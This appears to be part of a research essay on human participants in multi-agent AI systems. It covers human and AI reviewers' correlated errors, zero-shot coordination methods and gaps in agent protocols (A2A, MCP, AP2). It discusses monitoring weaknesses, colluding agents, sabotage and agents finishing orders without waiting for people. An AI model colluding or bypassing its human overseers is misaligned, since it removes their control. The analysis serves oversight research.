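Human participants can be held accountable. Critch and Krueger imagine people at every level of a hierarchy of AI systems. Existing laws assign duties within hierarchies, and these people would have a reason to be careful because society can punish them. This works only if the accountable person can change the outcome. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that such arrangements can fail in ways beyond the person's control, and that the law should avoid making that person a scapegoat. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, add that responsibility becomes harder to trace when many agents and operators interact. The threat of punishment also has to deter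 carelessness beforehand, because no court would be left to punish anyone after the kind of disaster that worries Critch and Krueger most.

### A vote or a veto

How much safety a human participant adds depends heavily on the power that participant has. In a hypothetical example, four AI agents agree on a harmful plan 10 percent of the time, going wrong together because they share one model. If each went wrong 10 percent of the time independently, all four would do so on only one plan in 10,000. A person who recognises 70 percent of their harmful plans then joins the group.

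Under majority vote, the four agents outvote the person who objects, and harm stays at 10 percent. If the plan needs the person's consent, the person blocks seven in ten harmful plans and harm falls to 3 percent. But people's attention lapses, especially when most plans are fine. If the person recognises only 20 percent of harmful plans, harm rises to 8 percent.

Refusing has a price as well. A person who wrongly turns down 5 percent of the good plans loses 4.5 percent of all plans, because 90 percent of them are good. In general, if *h* is the share of plans that are harmful, *r* the share of those that the person recognises, and *f* the share of good plans that the person wrongly refuses, then

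harmful plans that go ahead = *h*(1 − *r*)

good plans lost = (1 − *h*)*f*

If the person recognizes 70 percent of harmful plans, they stop a harmful plan 7 percent of the time and a good one 4.5 percent of the time. Including the person is then worthwhile if a harmful plan does at least two-thirds as much damage as a good plan does good. If they recognize only 20 percent, a harmful plan has to do more than twice as much damage as a good plan does good.

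The trade-off gets worse when harmful plans are rare. If one plan in 1,000 is harmful, even the attentive person refuses about 71 good plans for every harmful one. Refusing that many would be sensible if a harmful plan risked extinction, but absurd if the plans only concerned bandages. Even when the stakes are high, people who kept refusing good plans at that rate might soon lose the right to refuse.

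A case from Michigan suggests that human review can reduce errors but still miss many. The state used an automated system called MIDAS to accuse people of unemployment benefit fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93 percent of the accusations were wrong when no person reviewed them, compared with 44 percent when someone did. The difference is large, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a reviewer who lets through that many false accusations is hardly a strong safeguard.

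### Would an independent AI reviewer do as well?

The reviewer in this arithmetic does not have to be human. An AI reviewer that recognised the same 70 percent would also cut harm to 3 percent, and it would be cheaper, faster and never tired. If a human participant offers nothing more, Critch and Krueger's claim supports adding a second reviewer, whether human or AI.

The 70 percent, however, applies only to plans that the four agents have already got wrong. A reviewer that tends to make the same mistakes as the agents could do well on plans in general and badly on these. A good deal of evidence shows that AI systems share mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared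 with the 33 percent expected from guessing. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. When one model marked another's work, it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

More recent models have not escaped this. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right more than 90 percent of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

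*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* their average error correlation. For these three it comes to about 1.4, so the second and third judges together add less than half a judge's worth of evidence. A different design may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of AI judge, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors.

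People do err differently from models, though less so than one might hope. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions about topics such as facts, bias, deception and unsafe actions. It compares committees of three people with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Errors correlated at 0.41 between people and models, and at 0.60 between the two models. When Sonnet was wrong, the committees were right 37 percent of the time, and the published accuracy figures imply that Gemini was right about 24 percent of the time. If those rates carried over to the invented example, the people would cut harm from 10 percent to about 6.3 percent, and Gemini to about 7.6 percent. The people's advantage is modest, and both rates are far below 70 percent.

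The advantage was bigger on the task most like reviewing a plan, which was deciding whether a household robot should carry out an instruction. When the instruction spelled out the objects and actions, the committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. Against Gemini, the difference on unsafe tasks was smaller, at 20 to 8. The committees also refused 15 safe tasks that Sonnet accepted. The models did better at detecting deception in one set of reports about insider trading, where they caught four deceptive reports that the committees missed and the committees caught none that the models missed. Four cases are very few, but a person who is good at spotting dangerous instructions and poor at spotting lies would provide only partial protection against colluding AI systems.

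The committees' advantage also depended on working without AI help. When Shi and colleagues showed people three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, the share of Sonnet's errors that they answered correctly fell from 37 to 21 percent, no better than Gemini. The experiment was not designed to prove that the help caused the drop, but the result weakens the case for a human participant, who learns about a plan mostly from the agents proposing it. Having the person write down a judgement before reading the agents' might help.

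In some fields, people and machines go wrong together anyway. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, found that human and language-model errors in forecasting were positively correlated. They also worked out how much overlap is too much. In the simplest version of their model, someone who consults a second source of uncertain quality can be sure of gaining from it only if

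*γ* < *δ* × *s*

Here *γ* is the largest plausible covariance between the two sources' errors, *δ* is the smallest plausible covariance between the second source and the truth, and *s* is the share of the variation in the first source's estimates that is noise. Byun and Wilder had in mind a person consulting an AI system, but the same algebra applies to machines consulting a person. In that case, for a given correlation of errors, the condition gets harder to meet as the machines become more accurate. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that combining the best human forecaster of new ventures' success with the best model did not improve on the model alone.

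Small AI models, like people, can make different errors from leading models. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of just 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small, openly available ones. That appears to be more independence than people provide, although the tasks were different. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and independence helps little without accuracy. For example, deciding by coin flip whether to stop a plan would be independent of every model, but it would stop half of the good plans as well as half of the harmful ones.

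A protocol could require consent from both a person and an AI reviewer. In the invented example, if each recognised 70 percent of the harmful plans and their mistakes were unrelated, harm would fall to 0.9 percent. If each also wrongly refused 5 percent of the good plans, the good plans lost would make up almost 9 percent of all plans. Real mistakes overlap, so the gain would be smaller. A human participant can still improve safety by catching some harmful plans the AI reviewer misses, even if the person is the less accurate of the two.

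A person also has a stake in the outcome. In Critch and Krueger's worst cases, the Earth stops supporting human life. Every person has a reason to object to that, whereas an AI reviewer's concern for people depends on its training, which could have failed in the same way as that of the agents it reviews. This argument has no experiment behind it, and it is strongest for disasters that would reach the person in the protocol. In smaller cases, the person may have no stake or may even gain from the harm. The hospital's buyer is not a patient, and the manager of a colluding firm gains from high prices. Caring about the outcome also doesn't help anyone understand a complicated plan.

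Legitimacy is the one reason for including a human that would still hold if an AI reviewer were perfect. Two of the roles that Crootof and colleagues describe are giving reasons for a decision, so that others can accept it as legitimate, and protecting the dignity of those it affects. The patient who refuses the anaesthetic may be making a mistake, but a machine that predicted his best interests perfectly would still not have his consent. The human participant needs some authority to speak for the people affected, which is easier to arrange in a hospital than for all of humanity. Legitimacy alone can't support a claim about safety, because it doesn't show that fewer plans will do harm. It does matter for runaway coordination, which by definition people cannot redirect. An AI reviewer might block every harmful plan and still leave people unable to change what the agents were doing. The reviewer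 would have to answer to a person to give people that ability.

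## Why do agents that coordinate well with each other do badly with people?

A human participant can question or refuse a plan only if the other agents can work with people. Standard training for cooperative agents tends to produce agents that can't, even if nobody decides to exclude people, because of the partners the agents practise with.

In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself as partners. Training controls all the players and adjusts them to raise a shared score, so they can settle on any habit that suits the copies. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and depend on each other's hints. One set of agents learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play.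 A person would understand the word but wouldn't know that it meant the card was safe, so using plain words isn't enough to make a protocol easy for people to follow.

Self-play has produced programs that beat the best people at chess and Go. Carroll and colleagues explain why this success doesn't carry over to teamwork. In a competitive game, an agent prepares for its opponent's strongest reply, so a mistake by the opponent helps it. In one of their examples, the agent picks a move that guarantees it 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent blunders. In the cooperative version, a partner's mistake or unfamiliar habit hurts both players. The agent aims for an outcome worth 8 that depends on its partner making the matching move, but the partner does something else and both get 1, the worst result in the game.

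### Measuring the gap

A self-play score can't reveal this problem, because the partner has all the same habits. Researchers therefore use cross-play, which pairs agents from different teams or separate training runs. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, define the cross-play score of two agents *i* and *j*, in a task with two roles, as

*J*(*i*, *j*) = ½ E[*J*(*πᵢ*¹, *πⱼ*²) + *J*(*πⱼ*¹, *πᵢ*²)]

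Here *πᵢ*¹ is how agent *i* behaves in the first role, the *J* inside the brackets is the total reward that a pairing earns, and E is the average over chance. The formula has two terms because each agent takes each role once.

Suppose two companies sell purchasing agents to hospitals. When the agent that buys gloves sends no message by noon, it is giving up its share of the budget in the first company's product but keeping it in the second's. Each product works perfectly with copies of itself. If a hospital pairs the first company's glove agent with the second company's saline agent, a silent glove agent gives up money that the saline agent never spends. If the glove agent comes from the second company and the saline agent from the first, both spend the same money. The cross-play score averages these two failures, and the difference between the self-play and cross-play scores shows how much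 the agents rely on private conventions.

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together first. When a buyer returns from leave and takes over from one of the agents, the other agents need to be able to coordinate with the buyer in this way.

### Ten levers

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to show how self-play goes wrong. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. They earn 1 point if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The levers are identical, so the players can only choose at random, and they match one time in ten. Now suppose that matching on one of the levers earns 0.9 points instead of 1.

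An agent that trains with itself soon settles on one of the nine levers that are still worth 1 point, and scores 1 every time after that. A second agent, trained separately, probably settles on a different one of the nine. When the two are paired, they match one time in nine, so they score about 0.11 on average. If both had chosen the odd lever, they would have scored 0.9 every time. Self-play never leads to that choice, because an agent whose partner always chooses the same lever as it does would only lose a tenth of a point by switching to the odd one. For separately trained agents, the odd lever would be the better choice even if it were worth only 0.12.

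Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, shuffles the labels that the partner sees during training. In symbols, it looks for the behaviour *π* that maximises

E[*J*(*π*¹, *φ*(*π*²))]

where *φ* is a random relabelling that leaves the game itself unchanged. An agent that favours lever 3 now has a partner that might pull any of the nine equivalent levers, so its score drops to 0.11. The odd lever is the only one that stays put under every shuffle, and the agent learns to pull it.

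Other-play works only if the programmer knows in advance which features of the task are interchangeable. In *OvercookedV2* (2025), a test based on a cooking game, these features change with the kitchen layout, so there is no fixed list of them. Other-play can also leave a tie between several good but incompatible solutions. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) demonstrates this with a two-stage version of the lever game and adds a rule for breaking ties.

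Human partners pose a more basic difficulty because Hu and colleagues ask which training rule the designers of different agents should agree on, and people have not agreed to any. Two people in front of real levers might both pull the leftmost one, or a red one, and earn the full point. Other-play deliberately ignores such cues because it assumes that the players share no background. Still, Hu and colleagues report preliminary results in which other-play agents scored higher than self-play agents when playing Hanabi with people, so the method seems to help somewhat even with partners who never agreed to it.

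Including a person in the training is difficult because, as Critch and Krueger noted, training can adjust only the program, and the person keeps changing as they learn. People also can't provide as much practice as training takes. One cooking agent from 2026 trained for 3 billion steps, as many as in 15 million of the short games that its makers later asked people to play. Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes for human partners.

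### Cooking with strangers

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup, and carry it to a counter. Each delivery earns both cooks the same reward. They designed five kitchens to pose different coordination problems. In one, the cooks have to walk around a ring without bumping into each other, and in another, neither cook can finish a soup alone.

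The team recorded people playing together and trained two models to imitate them, each on a separate half of the recordings. One model served as a practice partner for a new agent, and the other stood in for a person in the tests, as a "human proxy". Self-play agents did extremely well when paired with themselves but struggled to match even a program that only imitated people when paired with the proxy. The agent that had practised with the imitation model did much better with the proxy.

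The team then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one type of agent. The agent that had practised with the imitation model beat the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly equalled the best of them in the other two. The overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues suspect it was smaller because people adapt. In the ring kitchen, self-play agents usually kept to one direction and repeatedly collided with their partner until the person gave way. In a cramped kitchen, people learned which route the agent always took and kept clear of it.

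A good team score can therefore hide that the person did all the adjusting. This matters for safety because a person who is busy staying out of the agents' way has less attention for judging their actions.

Two years later, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) replaced the recordings with a varied set of artificial partners, a method called fictitious co-play. The researchers trained 32 self-play agents from different random starting points and kept three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and finished. A new agent then practised with all 96. These partners were no longer learning, so the new agent had to do all the adapting, which is roughly the position of an agent working with a person.

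The weaker partners were essential. When Strouse and colleagues trained agents with only the finished versions of those partners, deliveries with a human proxy fell from 10.6 to 4.7 a game, and deliveries with a partner that moved at random fell from 8.6 to 1.0. In a study with 114 people, agents trained by fictitious co-play scored higher than both self-play agents and agents that had practised with an imitation of people. The participants also preferred the fictitious co-play agents.

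Practice partners can vary in skill and still all pursue the same goal. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more moves than onion soup. The score rewards onion soup, so every practice partner learns to make it. When a person who dislikes onions starts on a tomato soup, an agent trained with these partners spoils it. The paper proposes adding practice partners whose preferences score badly. The hospital's buyer might have the same problem if the buyer wants to keep a local supplier in business and the agents have practised only with partners that care about price.

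CoMeDi, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), searches for different conventions by rewarding each new practice partner for scoring badly with the earlier ones. An agent could cheat by recognising an unfamiliar partner and sabotaging the game, so an extra training step discourages this. In a user study with Overcooked, people who played with an expert human partner scored 3.25 on average, and CoMeDi was the only agent to beat that figure. The margin was barely significant (*p* = 0.045). *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model of possible partners on simulated players and then adjusts it with a small number of human games.

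### Hidden cards and new kitchens

In the original Overcooked tests both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything. Hanabi is harder because nobody can play well without hints. Self-play programs can average 24.61 out of 25 with copies of themselves, so their scores have plenty of room to drop when they play with people.

Testing with people is slow and hard to repeat. For their *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built human proxies from 147,621 games that people had played on a Hanabi website. They released 3,079 of the games to other researchers and kept the other games and the proxies private so that nobody could tune an agent to the test.

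Models trained only to imitate human players were too fragile. Three mistakes end a game of Hanabi with a score of zero, and in one test of three-player games these models scored zero about 71 percent of the time. Dizdarević and colleagues then trained them further by trial and error, with a penalty for straying from human play, which brought that figure below 1 percent. In two-player games, the finished proxies' most likely move matched the human player's 63 percent of the time.

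The average scores of several kinds of agent with the two-player proxies were:

| Agent | Average score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 |
| Practice with an imitation of people | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 |
| Other-play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the players' conventions in writing | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without them | 5.43 |
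| Imitation of people alone | 2.12 |

The proxies averaged 22.76. Off-belief learning came closest to that score without using any human games, while fictitious co-play, which did so well in the kitchen game, scored far lower. Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they had been random, so a hint can't acquire a secret meaning. Its result supports the idea that restricting what agents can learn makes it easier for a person to join them, even if no person takes part in the training.

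DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games, so its low scores are weak evidence about current models. The proxies are also biased, because all the recorded players followed one community's conventions, and a newcomer might play quite differently. Dizdarević and colleagues left tests with real people to future work.

A more recent study, *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), did test people. It starts from a finding by Jha and colleagues that self-play agents work better with people if they train in many different kitchens. In 2019, Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether their self-play agents failed partly because each had practised in only one kitchen, and so had never met most of the situations that a human partner gets into. If so, private conventions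 are only part of the problem.

Unfamiliar partners are still part of the problem. In a simple task where two agents had to reach the same goal, Jha and colleagues' method worked well with new goal positions but did worse with new partners. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both the environment and the partners. They trained a group of partners across many computer-generated kitchens, then trained a new agent with that group, again across many kitchens. The agent also had to predict what would happen next, which requires some idea of what the partner will do.

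They recruited 73 people, assigned each to one of two kitchens, and had them play one short game with each of six types of agent in random order. The new agent earned significantly more than the other five, although four of those had trained in the test kitchen and the new agent had never encountered it. Participants also rated the new agent the most adaptable, and found it less frustrating and less likely to get in the way. But the study covered only two kitchens and one game per pairing, and both players could see everything. Zhang and colleagues suggest *OvercookedV2*, which hides some information from the players, as a harder test.

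### A cat, a dog and a light bulb

Language models learn from human writing and need no self-play for a particular task, and their users can explain the situation to them, so they might seem to avoid these problems. Hayler and colleagues tested how well they coordinate in nine small games, each isolating one difficulty. The researchers explained cross-play in the instructions and asked the models to aim for a high cross-play score.

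In Cat and Dog, Alice sees an animal that a wall hides from Bob. She can end the game, pay to remove the wall, or signal by leaving a light bulb on Bob's side off or turning it on. Bob then names the animal or declines to guess. They share the reward:

| Alice | Bob | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the game | – | 1 |
| Removes the wall | Names the animal he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |
| Signals with the light | Guesses correctly | 10 |
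| Signals with the light | Guesses wrongly | −10 |
| Signals with the light | Declines to guess | 0.5 |

If both players know that "on" means cat, they earn 10 every time. Strangers don't know this, and "on" could just as well mean dog. Let *p* be the probability that Bob reads the signal as Alice meant it. If he guesses, signalling earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 on average, which beats the safe 5 from removing the wall only if *p* is above 0.75. Between strangers, *p* is about 0.5 and signalling earns about 0 on average, so Alice should remove the wall.

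The models often signalled anyway. In one game Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either code, and then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, wrote that the natural reading of "on" was dog. The same weakness appeared when Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs to play both roles. The programs averaged 9.75 when playing with themselves, 2.41 with another program by the same model, and −0.51 with a program by a different model. Many programs relied on alphabetical order, which fails if one partner has the instructions in German, where the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

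Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, played all nine games move by move, with the same model in both roles. Hayler and colleagues expect almost no failures in tasks this simple, so they count even a 4 percent failure rate as too high. By that standard, both models failed too often in seven of the nine games, with failure rates ranging from 4 to 53 percent. Revealing that the partner was an identical copy made the results worse. When playing Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75 percent of the time without this information, but only about 5 percent of the time with it. It acted as if its copy would find the same code natural, but the copies were not consistent about which code that was.

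More reasoning helped some models and not others. With more effort, GPT-5 mini's average score in Cat and Dog fell from 3.23 to 0.86, because longer reasoning more often led it to assume a shared convention that did not exist. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74 percent of the time at high effort. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it at most 11 percent of the time, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. A model's general ability therefore poorly predicts how it will treat a stranger.

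The trouble occurs mostly in first meetings. In a ten-round version of the game with different labels, pairs of the same model averaged 96 and 83 points out of 100. Agents that can't guess each other's code can work one out within a few rounds, but a person who joins later would have missed those rounds.

### Principles in plain language

Hayler and colleagues' remedy is a short text that all the developers add to their agents' instructions. It rules out any signal that the agents could swap for an equivalent one, and any division of roles they could just as well reverse. In Cat and Dog, the text worked for every pairing of the four models tested, including Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with each pair removing the wall and earning 5. Examples of good coordination from other games helped much less. Across the nine games, the text lowered the failure rate in six for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five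 for GPT-5.2.

But the principles also made the agents too cautious. In the ten-round game, both models' averages fell to exactly 50, because the agents paid to reveal the answer in every round and never developed a code. In another game, two agents must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. With the principles, Grok's agents more often waited for each other to go first. Their average score still improved a great deal, because a collapse lowers the score far more than a delay does.

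Hayler and colleagues did not test the principles with human players, and the human scores they cite come from an earlier study of a different game. The principles suit people better than other-play does, because anyone can read a paragraph and follow it. Cat and Dog gives a rough idea of how much reward agents lose by communicating openly. Agents with a private code earn 10 and agents that reveal everything earn 5, but a stranger can take over either role among the open agents without learning anything first. The payoffs are invented, so the loss in real work could be much smaller or larger.

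The game with the human scores gives some reason for optimism. One player sees which of the partner's cards is the target and can hint only by showing one of their own cards. Suppose the partner holds a red 1 and a blue 2, the target is the blue 2, and the first player holds a red 1 and a green 3. Showing the red 1 would suggest the wrong card, so a sensible player shows the green 3, and the partner infers that the target can't be the red 1. Language models that chose their moves one by one matched the human scores and mostly reasoned this way, although they sometimes failed where people probably wouldn't. When words and objects carry ordinary meanings, language models seem to share more with people than self-play agents do.

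An agent that coordinates badly with another machine may also still coordinate well with people. Hayler and colleagues mention a video of two Waymo self-driving cars that met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each trying to let the other through. This caution works well with human drivers, who usually just go. A cross-play test between machines would penalise the cars for a habit that makes them easier for people to deal with.

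### Beyond two players and one score

In 2020, Critch and Krueger doubted how well existing methods could include people. Those doubts no longer fully hold for small games with a fixed goal. In a cooking game, an agent can now join a stranger in a kitchen it has never seen and be a better partner than earlier agents that trained in that kitchen. In Hanabi, the best agent comes within two points of the human proxies' average score, though nobody has shown in that challenge that the proxies behave like real people.

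Most of this evidence comes from two players who share one score. A person who joins four purchasing agents has to follow several partners at once, and those partners may already have habits among themselves. Dizdarević and colleagues' three-player games are a small step toward this situation, but they could not test off-belief learning, one of their best two-player methods, because they had no trained three-player version. Another of their best methods, practice with an imitation of people, scored only 11.89 with three players. The shared score also rules out conflicting goals between the agents and the person, which is where a human participant would matter most for safety. The tomato soup example is the closest these studies come to such a conflict.

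Better coordination among strangers may also help machines more than people. The principles that let a Gemini agent work with a GPT agent could also make it easier for agents from competing companies to collude. Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that such findings could be used for cooperation or collusion, but think the risk of misuse is low because their games are simple and cooperative.

An agent can also adapt to a person without listening to them. Zhang and colleagues found that their agent changed its behaviour according to its partner's skill. In one situation, with a well-trained partner, it put its onion in the nearest pot and relied on the partner to add the next one. With a poorly trained partner, it walked to a fuller pot and completed a soup alone. This is sensible and probably raises the score, but a purchasing agent that adapted in the same way might notice that the buyer is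 slow and learn to finish orders without waiting for an answer.

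## What do today's agent systems and protocols lack for a human participant?

An agent that works well with strangers still cannot work with a person unless the system delivers the person's messages. The hospital's buyer needs to see the messages the four purchasing agents send each other, and to be able to change what they do by replying. In most systems of language-model agents, the buyer can give instructions, answer questions and approve actions, but cannot join the discussion where the agents settle their plan.

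### One order, from request to delivery

Suppose the buyer asks the hospital's system for enough supplies to cover a holiday week, at a cost of at most £10,000. The system is imaginary but follows a common design, in which a lead agent divides the job among other agents.

| Step | What the agents do | What the buyer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Wait for instructions | Set the goal and the budget |
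| Planning | The lead agent splits the money among the four purchasing agents | Nothing |
| Research | The purchasing agents check stock and ask suppliers' agents for prices | Answer a question, if an agent asks one |
| Agreement | The agents trade money and delivery dates until the plan fits the budget | Nothing |
| Approval gate | Stop before paying | Approve or reject the order |
| Delivery | Report the purchase | Read the receipt and complain |

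The agents coordinate during planning and agreement, when the buyer can do nothing. By the time the order reaches the gate, the glove agent may have persuaded the saline agent to give up £1,500, and the buyer sees only the totals. The buyer can reject the order, but the next round will also go on without the buyer unless the agents treat the buyer's reasons as a counter-offer.

*HAS-BENCH* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) criticises existing frameworks on these grounds, arguing that developers usually add people through interrupts, approval gates and review points, which leave them outside the system and bring in their judgement late. Wu and colleagues are promoting their own framework, but the protocols that agents now use support much of the criticism. Three of these protocols could each handle a different part of the hospital's order, one covering messages between agents, another access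 to tools, and the third payment.

### Agent2Agent

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol carries messages between agents from different makers. Google launched it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software. The first stable version, 1.0, came out in March 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body for open agent standards. It still seems to be current, since MuleSoft's *A2A Connector Release Notes* (2026) list A2A 1.0.0 for a release on 2 November.

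In A2A, each agent publishes a card that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and hands over a task without needing a person to arrange it. The delegating agent can follow the task's progress and collect the result, but according to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A hides the other agent's tools, memory, model and internal plan.

A2A's specification gives people no role of their own. The agent that sends a request acts for a user or for another system. An agent therefore represents the buyer, and a supplier's agent has no standard way to write to the buyer directly.

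A task can pause to ask for information. If the supplier's agent needs to know which loading dock to use, its task enters an "input required" state and the question goes to the hospital's agent. AG2, a framework for building agents, handles such questions with a function that the developer supplies. The developer can limit how long the agent waits, and the question does not appear in the final response. The function might show the question to the buyer and return whatever the buyer types, or it might pass the question to another model. The supplier's agent would have no way to tell which had happened.

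An agent can also pause a task to ask for permission. If the supplier's agent wants to charge extra for express delivery, it might ask the saline agent, which asks the lead agent, which asks the buyer. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out that A2A deliberately leaves open what such a permission covers, how long it lasts and how anyone can withdraw it. The buyer might agree to one express delivery and find that the saline agent has ordered ten. AGNTCY has an interest in publicizing this gap because it develops identity tools that could fill it, but the gap would still be a problem for the buyer.

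Engineers could give the buyer an address anyway. Because A2A hides whatever is behind a card, the hospital could publish one called "Implants buyer" and forward every message to the buyer's inbox. The other agents would then write to the buyer as they write to each other, which is most of what participation requires. But Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the protocol's message formats, lists card fields such as name, description, provider, version and security, and no standard field to show that a person will answer, works from nine to five and can handle perhaps ten messages an hour. Developers could put this in the description or add an extension, but other agents would have to understand it and slow down.

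### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, connects agents to tools and data, such as the hospital's stock records. The software on the agent's side is the client, and the software that offers the tool is the server. The current version is dated 28 July 2026, and the target date for the next is 30 March 2027 (Model Context Protocol, *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP*, 2026).

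MCP's specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call. It uses the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards means developers may do otherwise if they have a good reason. It also lets developers decide how the person takes part.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets firmer rules for cases where a server needs information from the user. Suppose the stock system finds 200 syringes close to their expiry date and needs the buyer to say whether to count them. The server returns a question to the client, which shows it to the buyer as a form. The buyer can accept and submit an answer, decline, or close the form without deciding. The client then repeats its original request with the buyer's response attached. Clients must show which server sent the question, offer clear ways to decline, and let users change their answers before sending them. The server must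 send the user to a web page to enter passwords or payment details, so that the client never receives them.

The buyer can say little through these forms. They accept text, numbers, yes-or-no answers and choices from a list, but not nested structures. The buyer could enter the number of syringes to count. To rearrange a plan in which the saline order depends on the glove order, the buyer would have to describe the change in a text box, if the server provided one. The server writes the question and can fill in a default answer. A refusal usually has no content, so it doesn't give the server a reason. Most importantly, the buyer cannot use elicitation to raise a question.

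MCP's latest version makes one form of human review less likely. The sampling feature let a server use the client's language model, and earlier versions recommended that a person be able to read and edit the server's prompts. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists sampling as due for removal and advises servers to contact a model provider directly. The client's user would then have no prompt to review.

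Some designs also provide for the user's absence. In a draft extension for file transfers, Model Context Protocol developers propose that the user approve each transfer before it starts. If no user is present, the agent's policy would determine whether the transfer goes ahead. Someone would have chosen that policy, but nobody would judge the particular transfer.

### Paying with a signature

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, requires more of the user than A2A or MCP does. The current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, is undated, but an unofficial guide, *Connect Google Payment with AI Agents* (2026), dates version 0.2.0 to April 2026. AP2's developers are continuing to standardise it in working groups at FIDO, an alliance that sets standards for secure sign-in.

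AP2 defines five roles: the shopping agent, the merchant, the merchant's payment processor, the provider of the payment details, and a "trusted surface", the screen where the user reads and approves a purchase. The user is not one of the five, but the trusted surface must run on ordinary, predictable code, with no language model handling its inputs or outputs. This makes it much harder for a shopping agent to misrepresent what the user is approving. Neither of the other protocols protects consent as strictly.

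The user gives consent through mandates, which are signed permissions that other parties can check. If the user is present, the shopping agent fills the basket and the user approves it. If the user is absent, the agent relies on an "open" mandate the user signed in advance, which might allow up to £3,000 of saline from an approved supplier before Friday. The user leaves the session after signing, as AP2's *Flow Examples* describe. The agent then fills the basket and signs it with its own key, and the merchant checks it against the limits in the open mandate. In one variant, the agent's provider signs the open mandate with its own key in place of the user's.

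Advance mandates control single purchases well but coordination poorly. If the buyer signs a £4,000 mandate for each of the four agents, expecting them to keep their combined spending below £10,000, they could spend £16,000, and each supplier would find its own order within the limits. To protect the user's privacy, agents show each supplier only the limits relevant to its purchase. The buyer could choose smaller mandates, but then the agents couldn't move money to wherever it was needed, which is the reason for coordinating. Version 0.2 also doesn't specify how one shopping agent might pass a mandate to another.

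### Waiting, objecting and changing the plan

A human participant needs a defined role with known permissions. All three protocols let developers describe what an agent may do, but none has a standard way to record that the buyer decides on implants, may veto saline and has no say over bandages. Without such a record, each developer decides which questions reach the buyer. A request for permission might also go to someone who has no authority to grant it.

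Human participants also need the agents to wait for them. MCP's July version makes waiting easier. Under the earlier design, a connection could stay open while a person read a question. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, this worked badly in large companies because the waiting connection used memory, other equipment might close it for being idle, and a routine software update could shut down the machine holding it. Now the server sends its question and finishes. The client can repeat the request later with the answer, and a different machine may handle it.

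This pauses one request but not the other agents. Suppose two agents share a £5,000 budget, and at 10:00 the saline agent asks the buyer for permission to spend £3,000 of it. At 10:05 the glove agent spends £2,500. When the buyer agrees at 10:20, the hospital goes £500 over budget, even though each agent waited when its instructions required it to. A protocol built for a human participant would need to reserve the £3,000 while the buyer was deciding, or check the budget again before acting on the answer.

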